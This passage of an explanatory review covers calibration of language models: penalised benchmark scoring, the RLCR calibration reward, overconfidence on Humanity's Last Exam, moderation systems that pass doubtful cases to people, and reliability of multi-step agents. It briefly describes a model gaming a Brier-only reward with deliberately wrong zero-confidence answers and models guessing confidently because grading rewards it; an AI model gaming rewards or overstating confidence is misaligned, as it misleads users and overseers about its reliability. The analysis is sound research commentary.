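This is above zero when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. The penalty is 1 point at $t = 0.5$, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. (The paper lists 2 as the penalty for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) Answering only when $p > t$ is Chow's rule for referrals, applied to exam scoring.

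An invented test of 100 questions shows how much the scoring matters. The model has a 95% chance of being right on 60 questions and a 20% chance on the other 40:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score without penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65 | −40 |
| Decline the 40 doubtful questions | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 48 |

A company that wanted to lead the usual rankings would choose the first policy, and a hospital would want the second.

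Researchers had used penalties before, mostly in special tests for false statements. Kalai and colleagues want them in the main benchmarks, because a few special tests cannot offset all the others. Stating the threshold also lets one model do well at every penalty, by answering more questions when $t$ is low and fewer when it is high. An examiner can check calibration without asking the model for a numerical confidence, by comparing error rates at different thresholds.

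The right penalty depends on the use, and Kalai and colleagues accept that any threshold in a general benchmark would be somewhat arbitrary. Their explanation also understates AI companies' responsibility. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and a company chooses its own training rewards, so it could penalise wrong answers without waiting for benchmarks to change. It would fall in the rankings, which is the pressure the paper describes, but a few points of accuracy seem worth giving up for fewer wrong answers in medicine or law.

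### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the training reward directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model also states a confidence $q$, and the reward subtracts its Brier score:

$$R = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2,$$

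where "correct" is 1 or 0. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 0.6, and only 0.20 if it states 1. In general, the best $q$ is the true probability $p$, and the average reward is then $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing its likeliest answer.

The first term is necessary because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. If the reward used the logarithmic score instead, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn $0.6 - 0.67 = -0.07$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence would earn 0. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty never exceeds 1.

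Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from a collection called HotpotQA. They removed some of the paragraphs that contained the evidence, so that the model could not always know the answer. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, including trivia, mathematics and science:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
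|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model that predicts errors | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The second row matches the results expected from a model that always claims 100% confidence. At 63% accuracy, such a model would have an ECE of 0.37 and an AUC of 0.50, the same values Damani and colleagues measured. On familiar questions, RLCR removed nearly all of this calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

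Most of the improvement came from the reward. Merely prompting the model trained for correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. When told to skip this analysis, the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09, and its answers were less than half as long.

The results are less impressive on unfamiliar tasks, where the average gap of 21 percentage points is too large for anyone who wants to act on the stated number. On these tasks, the model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers when only one could be right, so its confidences added up to more than 1. Ovadia and colleagues also found that calibration got worse on changed data.

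When the group trained on mathematics instead, RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but the second model did equally well and ranked errors better (AUC 0.78 against 0.67). Fine-tuning the model on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR lowered the ECE to 0.08, but it also reduced accuracy on other tasks to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone.

Later papers vary this method. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trains a similar Qwen model towards calibrated uncertainty targets and compares the result with a reward based only on the Brier score. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the reward of correctness minus the Brier score and adds confidence that the model states during its reasoning. All these methods need questions whose answers a program can check, so they don't directly apply to advice, summaries or long-term forecasts.

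### How recent models do

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Scale AI, one of its makers, ranks models by accuracy. It also asks each model to state its confidence and computes a calibration error. This error is a root mean square, so it counts large gaps between confidence and accuracy more heavily than ECE does. The results in the table come from a March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column shows the calibration error a model with the same accuracy would have if it stated 100% confidence in every answer.

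| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | If it always stated 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 94 |

Every model was badly overconfident. Gemini was the most accurate, but its calibration error was close to that of a model that never expressed any doubt. Claude and GPT-5 Pro did better by this comparison, but their errors of 46 to 49 points were still very large.

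Some of the measured error may come from mistakes in the exam's official answers. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gives the correct answer to such a question is marked wrong and so appears overconfident. Such mistakes could not explain gaps of nearly 50 points across the whole exam. Overconfidence is probably smaller on everyday questions, which models get right more often.

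Accuracy has since risen. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a results page from a company that tests models, listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. Higher accuracy lowers calibration error even for a model that always claims certainty, so these scores do not show whether stated confidence has become more informative.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test has 6,000 factual questions in six fields. Its index, which runs from −100 to 100, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and leaves the score unchanged when a model declines to answer. This matches the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 0.5, but they thought a separate test of this kind would not be enough.

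When the test launched, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Soon afterwards, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that four of 40 models scored above zero and that Gemini 3 Pro ranked first with 13 points, mainly because of its accuracy.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. In the April 2026 results, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, at 57%, but Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. By June, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, so a low rate, like a low ECE, does not show that a model is useful.

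The penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. In an invented example, two models are given 100 questions, and each declines some of them. The first gets 57 right and 34 wrong, and the second gets 30 right and 12 wrong. With a penalty of 1, the first model leads by 23 points to 18. With a penalty of 3, the first scores −45 and the second −6. A user for whom mistakes are serious should therefore prefer the second model, even though it gets fewer answers right, or use neither, since declining every question would score 0.

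### Passing doubtful cases to people

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, tested whether a language model doing content moderation could hand its doubtful decisions to people. The model judged whether a post broke a platform's rules on hate, violence and similar matters. It could answer yes or no, or report that it lacked evidence or that the rules were unclear. A small statistical model then used the language model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and these reports to estimate the chance that the decision was right. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the case went to a human reviewer.

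With GPT-4o mini on text posts, the system sent 16% of decisions to reviewers. The best simple rule, which used only the gap between the two highest token probabilities, sent 37%. The table covers about 900 test decisions, 150 of them wrong. The error and review counts are approximate because they are derived from the published scores. The last column gives the recalculated cost, with a review at 0.64 times the cost of a mistake, as in the study.

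| Rule | Cases reviewed | Errors caught | Needless reviews | Published cost | Cost, counting each error once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Gap between top two probabilities | 331 | 117 | 214 | $132 | about $210 |
| Combined estimate | 148 | 105 | 43 | $38 | about $120 |

The combined estimate clearly chose better cases to review, catching nearly as many errors as the simple rule with a fifth of the needless reviews. The fall in cost to $38 is much less convincing. Bachar and colleagues' printed formula adds the cost of every error the system misses and subtracts the cost of every error it catches, so it appears to count the benefit twice. If the benefit is counted once, the system costs only slightly less than trusting the model every time, because a review costs almost two thirds as much as a mistake. The system would save far more where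 mistakes are much more expensive than reviews, as in medicine.

The study used estimated review costs and assumed that a reviewer catches every error, which is doubtful given the experiments with radiologists. On a second dataset, of videos in 12 languages, the combined estimate cut the published cost for several models but not for the Qwen or Llama models. Asking the models to reason before answering raised their confidence without improving calibration, so the researchers left that step out. Using token probabilities without stated confidence raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%.

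Disagreement among human raters is a poor measure of the chance of a serious mistake. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), another moderation study, reports that a cheap model's confidence barely tracked how much people disagreed about a post. The model could be confident about sarcastic or coded comments that divided the raters. Still, its confidence was a better guide than rater disagreement to which automatic decisions were worth escalating. A platform therefore needs different measures for finding ambiguous posts and for avoiding serious errors.

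Developers can also make a model more cautious with prompts alone. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more ‘humble’ AI* describes BODHI, a set of prompts for medical models. The prompts tell the model to estimate its uncertainty and list missing information before it replies, and to recommend a human expert when the case is complex and confidence is low. With BODHI, GPT-4.1-mini asked for more information in 97.3% of 200 difficult medical scenarios, up from 7.8%, and its overall score rose from 2.5% to 19.1%.

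That is an improvement from a low base, but a model that asks for more information almost every time does little to help a doctor tell doubtful cases from clear ones. The scenarios were deliberately hard, so frequent questions may have been appropriate. A test on routine cases would show whether the model stops asking when it has enough information.

### Agents that take many steps

An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being right and the agent can't repair its mistakes, a 100-step task succeeds only $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the time. A 90% success rate would require each step to be right about 99.9% of the time. A model that stated 99.9% confidence in each step when the true rate was 99% would be almost perfectly calibrated on single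 steps, but the success rate this implies for the whole task would be 54 percentage points too high.

An agent's steps are not independent in practice. If every error came from misunderstanding the request at the start, and this happened in 1% of tasks, the success rate would be 99% however many steps followed. Agents can also notice a failed command and try again, or build on a wrong result until it is hard to undo. Multiplying the confidences of single steps may therefore give an estimate that is far too pessimistic or too optimistic, and there is no generally accepted way to combine them.

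Semantic entropy is also harder to apply to actions than to answers. A program can sample ten proposed commands before running any, but it then has to judge which ones would have the same effect. Two commands that delete a folder may differ by one character and destroy different data. The usual grading also doesn't encourage agents to report doubt. On SWE-bench, a test of software repair and one of the nine benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise, an agent that stops to report a doubt scores no better than one that submits a broken repair.

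RLCR offers a partial answer, because the model states one confidence for the final result of a long chain of reasoning, which avoids multiplying confidences across steps. An agent could do the same for a whole task and update the number as it works. Checking its calibration would take many finished tasks with known outcomes, which are scarcest for the longest tasks. The agent would also need a reliable estimate before any action it can't reverse, such as making a payment or deleting a database, because a confidence stated at the end would come too late.
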